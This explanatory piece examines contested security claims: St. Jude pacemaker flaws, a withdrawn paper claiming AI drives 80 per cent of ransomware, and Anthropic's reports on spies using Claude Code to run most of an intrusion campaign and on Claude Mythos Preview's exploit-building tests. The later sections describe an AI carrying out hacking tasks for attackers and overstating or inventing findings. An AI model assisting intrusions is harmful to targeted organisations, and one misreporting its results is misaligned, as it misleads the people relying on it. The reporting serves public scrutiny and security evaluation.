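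Carl Livitt, a partner at Bishop Fox, told the court in *Preliminary Expert Report of Carl D. Livitt* (2016) that the claims about St. Jude's security were "by and large, accurate". St. Jude had asserted in its lawsuit that the bedside monitors could not change an implant's treatment settings, which Livitt called "demonstrably false".

Green explains that implants are hard to secure because a doctor in an unfamiliar emergency room may need to control one within seconds, and a forgotten password could kill the patient. Many manufacturers solved this by requiring the doctor to bring a device close to the patient's chest before the implant would accept potentially harmful commands, but St. Jude did not.

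This check was not independent. The defendants paid for it, and the team worked in MedSec's offices, on MedSec's devices, following MedSec's instructions. Livitt says that to stay impartial, his team did no research of its own, but this meant it examined only what MedSec chose to show. Bishop Fox paid Green for a few days' work. The results still deserved some weight, because St. Jude owned the same equipment and could have exposed a false result by repeating the tests.

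Livitt also declined to support his clients' claim about the crash attack, one of the two attacks that Muddy Waters had put at the front of its report two months earlier. One attempt on a defibrillator had no effect. A pacemaker lost its radio link for about ten days, although the clinic computer could still reprogram it at close range. The electrical pulses of both implants weakened during the tests, and Livitt could not establish why. He said he lacked the evidence to judge whether the attack was likely to disable an implant.

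### What the government confirmed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had opened an investigation in August 2016, and on 9 January 2017 it and the Department of Homeland Security confirmed that the bedside monitor had vulnerabilities. CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017), the government's technical advisory, credits MedSec with finding a weakness in the connection between the monitor and St. Jude's network. St. Jude had confirmed the weakness, which scored 8.9 out of 10 for severity, and had begun sending the monitors an automatic fix. Mezher's *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices* (2017) reports that MedSec's chief executive and Nayak thought serious flaws remained, including some that could let an attacker send unauthorised commands.

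A repair for the pacemakers themselves came in August 2017. FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) confirmed that an unauthorised person could use commercially available equipment to access a patient's pacemaker and drain its battery or make it pace wrongly. The FDA had already approved these devices and had little to gain from finding them insecure, so its confirmation is the best independent check on the claim that the flaws existed.

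The FDA classed the repair as a recall covering 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The FDA and Abbott Laboratories, which by then owned St. Jude, recommended against removing the devices. Patients could instead have new software installed at a clinic in three minutes. In earlier updates, 0.003 per cent of devices had stopped working completely, a rate that would mean about 14 failures among the 465,000. The FDA knew of no patient whom the flaws had harmed, so the update was not clearly worth the risk for everyone, and the agency told doctors to weigh the decision with each patient.

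Muddy Waters had been less reliable about the size of the danger than about its existence.

| What Muddy Waters said | What others found |
|---|---|
| Attacks could work within roughly 50 feet | Livitt measured about 10 feet, and calculated that better equipment could reach 45 feet or more |
| Low-level hackers could exploit key flaws | CISA said that the network weakness would take "high skill" |
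| Attacks could theoretically happen on a very large scale | Green called this "strictly hypothetical", since MedSec had not alleged a specific flaw that would allow it |
| Resynchronisation devices probably had the same flaws | The FDA's recall included resynchronisation pacemakers |

The two sides disagree about the skill required partly because they were assessing different flaws. CISA was rating the monitor's connection to the network, not the implant's failure to check commands. Bishop Fox needed only three hours to take control of a monitor and send commands, but its team were specialists following instructions. Muddy Waters said its staff, who had no security background, had reproduced some of the key steps, though MedSec had presumably shown them how. Repeating an attack is much easier than discovering it, so the skill an attacker needs depends heavily on whether someone publishes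 the method.

### What St. Jude had to lose

St. Jude had at least as much money at stake as its accusers. Abbott had agreed to buy it for about $25 billion, and *Muddy Waters report claims St. Jude Medical's cardiac devices are vulnerable*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cited a Bloomberg report that the acquisition could collapse if the allegations proved true. An admission could also have reduced device sales and helped patients who wanted to sue. Muddy Waters disclosed its bet in the first sentence of its report. St. Jude's denial of 26 August did not mention the acquisition, so readers who had not followed the business news could easily take it for a neutral technical correction.

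In April 2017, after inspecting St. Jude's plant in California, the FDA sent Abbott a warning letter, *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.)* (2017). It revealed that St. Jude had commissioned an outside security assessment dated 2 April 2014, more than two years before the Muddy Waters report. St. Jude had not accurately carried the findings into its own risk ratings, so it rated as acceptable several risks that the assessors had found were not under control. The assessors had also found that an attacker could exploit a feature meant to give doctors access in an emergency, but St. Jude recorded the feature as a safety measure and not as a hazard.

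In its letter, the FDA does not accuse anyone of deliberately hiding the findings, and careless procedures could also explain the record. Either way, St. Jude's public reassurances had left out these important findings. Its denial had said that several independent organisations, including Deloitte and Optiv, had assessed its software. The FDA does not name the firm behind the 2014 assessment, so it may have been neither of these two.

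The company's private response to the warning was also more serious than its public one. According to the same letter, St. Jude updated its risk assessment after a third-party report dated 25 August 2016, the day Muddy Waters published, and began a pilot release of repaired monitor software on 7 December. Fortune (2016) reported that the company announced a medical advisory board on cyber security in October. Meanwhile, it was still suing the people who had issued the warning. The Am Law Litigation Daily (2019) reported that the sale to Abbott closed on 4 January 2017, five days before the government advisories. Agencies often hold back an advisory until a repair is ready, so this timing does not prove a cover-up.

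A separate fault, unrelated to hacking, shows more clearly how St. Jude handled bad news. Lithium deposits were draining the batteries of some defibrillators early. The FDA examined 42 of St. Jude's analyses from 2011 to 2014 and found that the company had repeatedly called the cause undetermined even when its supplier had provided evidence of the deposits. Presentations to managers and medical advisers in November 2014 stated that no deaths had resulted, although in August the company had finished analysing a device from a patient whose death the FDA linked to the fault. St. Jude distributed defibrillators with this battery until October 2016. It later agreed to pay $27 million to settle allegations that it had knowingly sold defective devices (U.S. Department of Justice's *St. Jude Agrees to Pay $27 Million*). A settlement is not a court's finding of guilt, but together with the 2014 assessment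 this history makes MedSec's fear that St. Jude would suppress its findings look reasonable. MedSec could have taken the findings to the FDA, however, so that fear does not explain why it needed a share of the trading profits.

Abbott inherited the lawsuit and soon faced a similar accusation. Star Tribune's *Muddy Waters takes to Twitter in latest dispute with Abbott Labs* (2017) reported that Abbott had offered a settlement under which Muddy Waters could not tell the FDA or Homeland Security about flaws in Abbott's devices without a subpoena. Even with one, it would have had to notify Abbott and wait 14 days. Abbott confirmed that the quoted passage was genuine, but said Muddy Waters had cut the next sentence, which said the terms were not meant to interfere with government inquiries. Neither side would release the whole proposal.

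### The collapse that did not come

Muddy Waters was wrong about St. Jude's business. Abbott completed its purchase of the company for about $25 billion, and Mezher noted a week later that the predicted recall and halt in sales had not happened. St. Jude had issued a recall in October 2016, but for the battery fault. A security recall followed in August 2017, but new pacemakers came with the update installed, so there was no need for a two-year halt in sales. Muddy Waters had estimated that a repair would take at least two years, but the first one reached the bedside monitors in under five months, and the pacemaker update was ready within a year.

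Following the advice to unplug the monitors would have harmed some patients. Doctors use them to spot problems early, and the January repair reached the monitors through the same connection, so the FDA told patients to leave them plugged in.

Precautions cannot fully explain why no attacks are known, because the pacemakers were not updated until a year after the warning. An isolated attack might have gone unnoticed, since doctors would seldom suspect a hacker when a heart patient died at home, but an attack on thousands of people would have been hard to miss. Green thought the danger to most patients was small because few people have enemies with both the skill and the desire to kill them this way. He still wanted manufacturers to fix such flaws because they could be fatal.

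Medtech Insight's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues* reported in September 2017, after the recall, that Abbott still appeared to be pursuing the lawsuit even though the FDA had confirmed the vulnerabilities. Abbott eventually settled with Muddy Waters and soon afterwards released a second security update for St. Jude's implants, according to Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*.

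## The claim that AI drives 80 per cent of ransomware

In April 2025 two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two employees of Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based tools for managing security risk, published a paper claiming that artificial intelligence was behind 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. The paper included no statement of interests, whereas Muddy Waters had disclosed its bet against St. Jude at the start of its report. The figure circulated for about six months before security practitioners debunked it and MIT's business school withdrew the paper.

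Ransomware gangs use software that locks a victim's files until they are paid. They often copy the files first and threaten to publish them. In some gangs, a core group writes the software and rents it to partners, called affiliates, who break into companies with it and share the ransom.

The 80 per cent figure described past attacks, so the prevention paradox could not explain an error in it. Only records of those attacks could support the figure.

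### What the authors counted

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83 per cent, to "AI-enabled" groups. In their summary they made the much stronger claim that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". A gang may use AI without AI driving its attacks.

Their own tables show where both numbers came from.

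| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Source cited for the "AI-enabled" label |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page about attacks expected in 2025 |
| Black Basta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Vendor's post on detecting the ransomware |
| DragonForce | 84 | Vendor's page on one attack |
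| FunkSec | 74 | Vendor's study of the group |
| Play | 340 | Not labelled |
| Medusa | 199 | Not labelled |

The eight labelled groups' attacks add up to exactly 2,272, so the authors counted every attack by a group once they had labelled it. If a single LockBit affiliate had asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email, all 815 LockBit attacks would have counted as AI-driven. (In one table the authors swapped the figures for ALPHV and Black Basta, which doesn't affect the total.)

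The ten groups together made exactly 2,811 attacks in 2024. The 80 per cent figure is therefore the share of ten selected groups' attacks that eight of them carried out, but the paper presented it as a share of ransomware in general. The paper also called all ten groups "AI associated" in the heading of another table. If it had counted Play and Medusa as AI-enabled too, the result would have been 100 per cent.

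Siegel and colleagues wrote in a caption that the ten groups accounted for almost 80 per cent of all ransomware attacks. If that is right, there were about 3,500 attacks in total and the eight labelled groups carried out about 65 per cent of them. But the caption may repeat the 80.83 per cent figure and describe it differently.

They described AI's role as increasing, but by their method AI's share of attacks fell slightly in 2024. In 2023 the same eight groups carried out 2,262 of the ten groups' 2,751 attacks, or 82.2 per cent. The 2023 figures are doubtful, though, because they include 117 attacks by RansomHub, which first appeared in February 2024.

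### Where the labels came from

The authors' table of AI-enabled groups cites only advisories from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American government's civilian cyber defence agency, for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and Black Basta. Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the cited CISA advisories mentions AI. Without these four groups, 565 of the 2,811 attacks remain, or 20 per cent.

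Even 20 per cent is generous, because more than half of the 565 attacks were Akira's, and the title of the page cited for Akira warns that the group was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025. That forecast is not evidence about 2024, and excluding Akira as well lowers the share to 9 per cent. The titles of the Cactus and DragonForce sources do not mention AI. FunkSec's label is the best supported, since several research teams had concluded that someone used AI to help write the group's software. FunkSec accounted for 74 attacks, or 2.6 per cent.

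These lower figures show only how much of the 80 per cent remains when each label needs a source that supports it. They are not estimates of how often ransomware gangs used AI, because a group whose label lacks a good source may still have used it, and FunkSec may not have used it in every attack.

### Ordinary software relabelled as AI

The paper also gives examples of what AI-powered ransomware can do. Clop looked for the most valuable documents, LockBit's latest version started encrypting at night or at weekends, and REvil set its ransom according to what the victim could afford. None of this requires AI. A program can select documents by file type and use a timer to start at night or at a weekend, and a criminal can read a company's accounts to decide how much to demand. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont, whom Gooding quotes, objected: "No, REvil don't use AI to set ransom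 demands, CISA never said that."

Siegel and colleagues also gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of "AI-powered self-propagating attacks". Both date from 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT, and both spread by following fixed instructions, as Mirai did with its list of 62 passwords. Marcus Hutchins, who ridiculed the paper on LinkedIn, was well placed to judge this example, having halted WannaCry in May 2017 by registering a web address. The program looked up that address before it ran and stopped if it got an answer.

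Hutchins objected that the authors counted a group as using AI if it used AI for anything at all, and that they never explained how they knew it did. The tables support the first objection. He also said that he had tracked many of the groups in his job and that they did not use AI. That is hard for an outsider to know, because a gang member can ask a chatbot for help without leaving any trace in the attack. But the authors had made the claim, so they were responsible for providing the evidence.

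Beaumont mocked the paper for including Emotet, a program that criminals used to deliver other malware, saying that it hadn't existed for many years. Police dismantled its network in January 2021, but it came back that November and was still active in early 2023. Hutchins said that several of the groups in the paper had died out before 2023. Conti and Maze had, but the paper mentions them only as examples and doesn't include them in the eight groups it counts, so removing them would make it less absurd without changing the 80.83 per cent.

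The authors made a similar mistake with phishing. They wrote that AI-generated phishing emails had increased by more than 1,000 per cent since 2022 and cited a press release from SlashNext, an email security company. The release's title refers to a 1,265 per cent increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT, a figure that includes emails people wrote themselves.

### Who stood to gain

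Safe Security calls itself "the AI-Driven Cyber Risk Management company". In the paper, its staff and the MIT researchers advised organisations to use AI to manage their cyber risk, and cited a Safe Security blog post about its own product in support. The vendor's involvement was clear, because the title page named each author's employer. Vidit Baxi was a co-founder of Safe Security and its head of information security, and Sharavanan Raajah was one of its researchers.

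The title page did not mention that the lead author, Michael Siegel, the director of Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, also had a tie to the company. Safe Security lists him on its *Technical Advisory Board*, and archived copies show his name there in February and September 2025, before and after the paper came out. The critics were right about him. Techzine also reported that two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board and that the company funded the collaboration. The company's page describes a board of technical advisers, not a board of directors. The other academic on it, Debayan Gupta, is listed as a professor of cryptography with no university named, and he was not an author of the paper. The authors did not say who had paid for the work.

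MIT also had something to gain. Its cybersecurity group is a consortium, and Gooding notes that member companies pay to collaborate on its working papers. A striking figure could attract attention and members, while Safe Security benefited from the university's name, which it already used to sell its product. Safe Security's notice *Business operations and technology leader Suja Chandrasekaran joins SAFE's Board of Advisors* describes its algorithms as "co-developed with MIT". McAfee's trillion-dollar figure had gained credibility from Purdue University in a similar way. The Purdue researchers disowned that figure, whereas Siegel was the first author of the paper that made the 80 per cent claim.

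A commercial tie doesn't prove that anyone deliberately distorted the results, and not all of the group's work favoured sellers of AI tools. Later in 2025, Siegel co-wrote a conference paper which found that AI was ineffective at managing cyber risk in industrial control systems when the datasets were small and noisy.

### From working paper to headline

Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan promoted the figure as a finding, announcing in its *Newsletter #59* (2025) that researchers "were able to determine" that 80 per cent of ransomware attacks were now powered by AI. The claim then appeared in the title of an MIT Sloan blog post, according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

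The trade press repeated the claim with even more confidence. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and rested on comprehensive real-world data. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* (2025) inverted the figure, as if the authors had shown that the other fifth was free of AI. Not every security professional was sceptical. Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, told fellow practitioners that criminals were adopting AI faster than the industry had predicted.

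At the end of October, Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and "almost complete nonsense". MIT Sloan took it down around the same time, and the press was reporting the withdrawal by early November 2025. The school posted a note that the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews" and gave the blog post a more neutral title. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* points out that the TechRadar journalist who had repeated the claim also reported the criticism, without mentioning his earlier article.

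Siegel promised a revised version. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes him as saying the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it" and that companies could prepare. The authors had claimed to offer "hard data and real-world evidence", so asking for a way to measure AI use amounted to abandoning the central claim. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), which covers the last quarter of the year, mentions neither the paper nor a replacement. It promotes another study by members of the group, which analysed just over 70 documented AI-related cyber incidents of all kinds from 2023 to 2025. Even if those were only a selection, they are very few compared with 2,272 ransomware attacks in a single year.

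The people who exposed the error earn their living from security. Beaumont investigates break-ins, and Gooding wrote her account for Socket, which sells protection against malicious software packages. They had some interest in debunking the claim, since correcting a well-known university wins attention, but a frightened public would also have been good for business. Their main argument did not depend on trusting them, because anyone could have added up the eight groups.

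Critics of the claim sometimes overstated their case. Beaumont wrote that generative AI ransomware was "not a thing" and that he had never seen an incident involving it. FunkSec was already a likely counterexample, and two months earlier Anthropic had reported that a criminal was using its Claude model to develop ransomware for sale.

Beaumont was also commenting on a survey of 1,100 security leaders for the vendor CrowdStrike, in which 38 per cent named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. He blamed both the vendor and the security leaders who answered. The analyst Harlan Carvey observed that such a survey shows what people fear, not what attackers do. The loss surveys behind the cybercrime totals at least asked people what had happened to them.

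### Looking for AI in real malware

Better evidence came from examining malware and investigating break-ins. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malicious files with some connection to AI. It then searched records from customers' computers and found 12 of the files. The other 97 per cent seemed to exist only in laboratories, testing systems and public collections where people upload suspicious files.

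Most of the 405 files were never meant for real victims. The largest category was demonstrations, some of which demanded payment to a bitcoin address from which nobody could recover the money. Companies had uploaded other files to test their own defences. A third category was conventional malware named after a popular AI product to lure people into installing it.

The 12 files on customers' computers included seven versions of FunkSec's ransomware, all compiled between 1 and 6 January 2025. Unit 42 took this pace as a sign that AI had helped write them. The pace is weak evidence by itself, since a programmer can change a few lines and compile a new version in minutes, but other researchers had reached the same conclusion about FunkSec. Several of the remaining five files had little to do with AI. The most widespread was a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations, and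 the team included another file only because it came with AI-themed bait.

The 97 per cent and 80 per cent figures cannot be compared directly, because Unit 42 counted files and Siegel and colleagues counted attacks. One file can hit many victims, as the recipe application did. A gang can also use AI to research a victim or write a convincing email without putting anything unusual in its software. Unit 42 started from files that somebody had already linked to AI, so it would have missed AI-written malware that looked ordinary. It had data only from Palo Alto Networks' customers, and its records of their computers end in June 2025, more than a year before publication.

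The company had an interest in the result too. It reported that its products had blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, a finding that helps it sell them. But it also said that AI had not helped the malware evade detection and that existing methods were enough, which a vendor trying to sell a new defence against AI would be unlikely to say. In an earlier article, Unit 42 had also warned that demand for stories about AI made such attacks look more common in the media than they were.

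Evidence from break-ins points to more familiar causes. In Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026), weaknesses in how organisations check users' identities, such as stolen passwords, mattered in almost 90 per cent of investigations. The company has a reason to stress this, because it agreed in 2025 to buy CyberArk, which sells identity security, for about $25 billion. But Beaumont had also named misused passwords, along with unpatched equipment, as the usual way in. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) reported that attackers still relied on familiar techniques in the first half of 2026, with some early use of AI.

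The same Palo Alto Networks investigations gave some support to the other side. Milburn (2026), in *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026*, says the company studied more than 750 incidents and found that, by one measure, the time attackers took to get data out had fallen from five hours to about 72 minutes. The company thought AI might be part of the reason, but better-organised gangs and a ready supply of stolen passwords could also speed attackers up, and the figure alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

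None of these reports measures the share of ransomware attacks in which the attackers used AI. To measure it, investigators would have to record evidence of AI in each attack, and they would still miss chatbot-written emails and scripts that look like human work.

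## Anthropic's warnings about AI-run hacking

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has a team that searches its usage records for criminals and spies. Outside investigators seldom learn whether an attacker used a chatbot, so Anthropic's warnings draw on evidence they lack, which also makes the warnings hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic also sells Claude to companies that want to defend themselves against hacking, so it gains if people believe that AI has changed hacking.

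Two of Anthropic's warnings reached governments. In November 2025 it reported that spies had used Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to offer to everyone.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), hackers working for the Chinese state, whom the company labelled GTG-1002, used its programming tool Claude Code against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days investigating, closed the accounts and informed the authorities.

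Anthropic's new claim was about how much of the hackers' work a chatbot had done. The company estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from searching networks for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In a shorter summary, it put human involvement at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign.

Anthropic said it had derived the percentage from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. It gave two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the result for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude took two to six hours and the person took five to twenty minutes. People supplied between 1 and 14 per cent of the time in these examples, which roughly fits the claim. But time is a loose measure of who did the work, because a person who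 decides in five minutes which break-in to attempt may contribute more than Claude did in the hours of scanning beforehand.

The percentage also leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part of the operation was building the software that passed tasks to Claude, which people had to do. He estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. His account, in which a few skilled people could do the work of ten, is more modest than the claim in the report's summary that the attack ran "largely without human intervention".

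A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the summary, which had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody could type that fast, but any script can send requests at that rate, so the speed shows only that the hackers had automated their use of Claude.

Anthropic also admitted that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Claude claimed to have passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. A company that wanted only to advertise its model would probably have left this out.

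### Why security practitioners doubted it

Security companies that expose a hacking campaign usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and files the intruders used, so that other organisations can search for them. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, who two weeks earlier had attacked the claim that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware, said in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) that the omission "strongly suggests they don't want to be called out". Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research laboratories that had information-sharing agreements with it. That may well have helped the defenders who received them, but it gave the public nothing to check.

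The Stack, a British technology publication, pointed to a better example, a report that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier. It described another group that Volexity believed was using a language model, and it included indicators of compromise. Volexity had no access to the model's records, so it inferred the use of AI from the pace of the campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic had the records but disclosed very little about the break-ins. Outsiders would have needed both the records and details of the break-ins to confirm Anthropic's account.

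According to the same article, Anthropic had overstated Claude's skill before. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then its head of information security, wrote that the Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan showed that Opus seemed to have invented the flaw and the fix in Clinton's example. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad audience of non-experts.

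Other practitioners doubted that any model could do what Anthropic described. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, asked in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) why the models should obey attackers 90 per cent of the time when everyone else got flattery, refusals and nonsense. The difference may be that a programmer notices every failure because the program has to work, while hackers attacking 30 organisations can discard the failures and keep the handful of successes. Ars Technica thought the small number of successes made the campaign less impressive, but it is hard to say whether a handful out of 30 is poor without knowing how often human spies get into similar targets.

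Some critics questioned who was behind the hacking. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was watching, unless they wanted to be seen. Klein said the evidence for a Chinese state group included overlaps with earlier operations, the choice of targets, and the fact that the hackers worked office hours and took weekends off. He said he could not disclose all of the evidence. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attacks, lists the group with a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored.

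Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the harshest accusation. He told Senator Chris Murphy, who had raised the alarm about the report, that people seeking "regulatory capture" were playing him and that Anthropic wanted rules that would eliminate open-source models. Meta had released models that anyone could download, so it stood to lose from such rules, while Anthropic might have gained.

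The story spread despite the doubts. CyberScoop's sceptical article opened by saying the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was the number they had targeted. Within two weeks the chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security and two colleagues asked Anthropic, Google and the encryption company Quantum Xchange to testify, although the committee's headline called the operation only "partially autonomous". According to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, members concentrated on the Anthropic report at the hearing, and the witnesses included Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities.

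### The announcement of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 that team published the technical case for the second warning. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser and then build exploits, or working methods of using a flaw to attack. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described "thousands" of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical.

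Anthropic compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. It gave both models flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser and asked for working exploits. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. In a wider test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos took complete control of a program in ten cases, and Opus in none. Success was still rare, with ten cases from roughly 7,000 starting points, but an attacker can afford many failures if attempts are cheap. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

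The Firefox result also means that the spies' achievement in the November report involved less technical skill than "AI-orchestrated" might suggest. Carlini and colleagues put Opus 4.6's success rate at building exploits on its own near zero, yet Anthropic had said that an earlier Claude was already exploiting flaws in live networks in September 2025. Both can be true because the report's example involved a flaw in a web service, which is usually far easier to exploit than a modern browser.

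Outsiders could check few of the flaws at first, because more than 99 per cent of them were still unrepaired and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that this made some of its claims difficult to verify. For several of the flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that Anthropic had written the same text by April, though the flaw itself still needs testing.

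Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic opened Mythos to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later explained that Mythos's skill at building exploits and joining them into complete attacks had worried the company most. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants.

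### The charge of marketing

Bruce Schneier, whose warning about insecure devices had largely come true with Mirai, did not believe this one. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, he called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He said journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically until everyone thought Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which was "just not true". He also objected that developers had repaired almost none of the flaws, that something about the data seemed fishy, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

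A seller that calls its product too dangerous for general release also tells buyers that the product is powerful. According to the launch announcement, once the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to Mythos and $125 per million it produced. Many of the partners were large companies likely to remain customers. Anthropic also had political reasons to seem indispensable, because the US government had designated it a supply-chain risk. CyberScoop reported that members of Congress asked about that designation and whether the government was using Mythos at a private briefing led by Graham.

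The company had reasons to keep quiet as well. It was giving up sales to everyone outside the programme, at least for a time, and inviting regulation that could delay its own releases. It had to concede in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such models. Its November report had also shown customers that spies had used Claude to break into companies before Anthropic noticed.

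Other security professionals disagreed about Mythos even when they shared a commercial interest. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps told Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Signals Potential AI-Driven Shift in Cybersecurity*, that the model appeared to "materially change the economics" of attacks. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, complained of the "usual industry fanfare" and warned of the work that such tools would create. Both men's employers sell security services.

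### Tests on simulated networks

The best independent check came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. It does not sell AI or security products, although it depends on developers for early access to their models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

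The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the same model. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the new version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three for the April version. The new version also completed a second simulation, modelled on an industrial site, in three of ten attempts, where the April version had failed. With only ten attempts, the improvement from three to six could have been luck, since three successes are consistent with a true rate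 of about 7 to 65 per cent and six with about 26 to 88 per cent. The institute's other measurements make a real improvement more likely. In November 2025 it had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos then did better than the faster trend predicted.

These simulated networks were easier to attack than most real ones. The institute had already given the model access to the network, which an attacker must normally gain first. The networks were small and deliberately vulnerable, nobody was defending them, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the tests may have understated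 what Mythos could do, because its performance was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computing.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos both averaged around 22 steps. Anthropic's claim of a leap was therefore sound, but a competitor's model did equally well within weeks and did not cause a wave of attacks.

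### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Some of the disagreement came from treating two skills as one. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. On this combined measure, the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Earlier comparisons had shown the two models as level, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos.

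Epoch's result is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Epoch attributes much of the lead to four sets of tests. One was the British institute's simulations, but Anthropic created another and says it supported the development of the other two. Anthropic's involvement doesn't make the results wrong, and other developers' models took the same tests, but a sceptic would give the British results more weight.

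Epoch's evidence was less clear on Anthropic's superiority at finding flaws, which Schneier had disputed. Twenty-one large organisations reported 262 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 than their 2025 average. But the organisations using Mythos were also searching much harder than before, with up to $100 million in free credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. A start-up called AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

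The people who maintain the software gave mixed reports.

- Mozilla repaired 271 vulnerabilities that it found in Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. It compared the model to elite human researchers, but said it had found no new kinds of flaw.
- Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought that Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers.
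- Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that is built into countless products, received five reports. One was a real vulnerability, of low severity, and he saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the AI tools he had already used.
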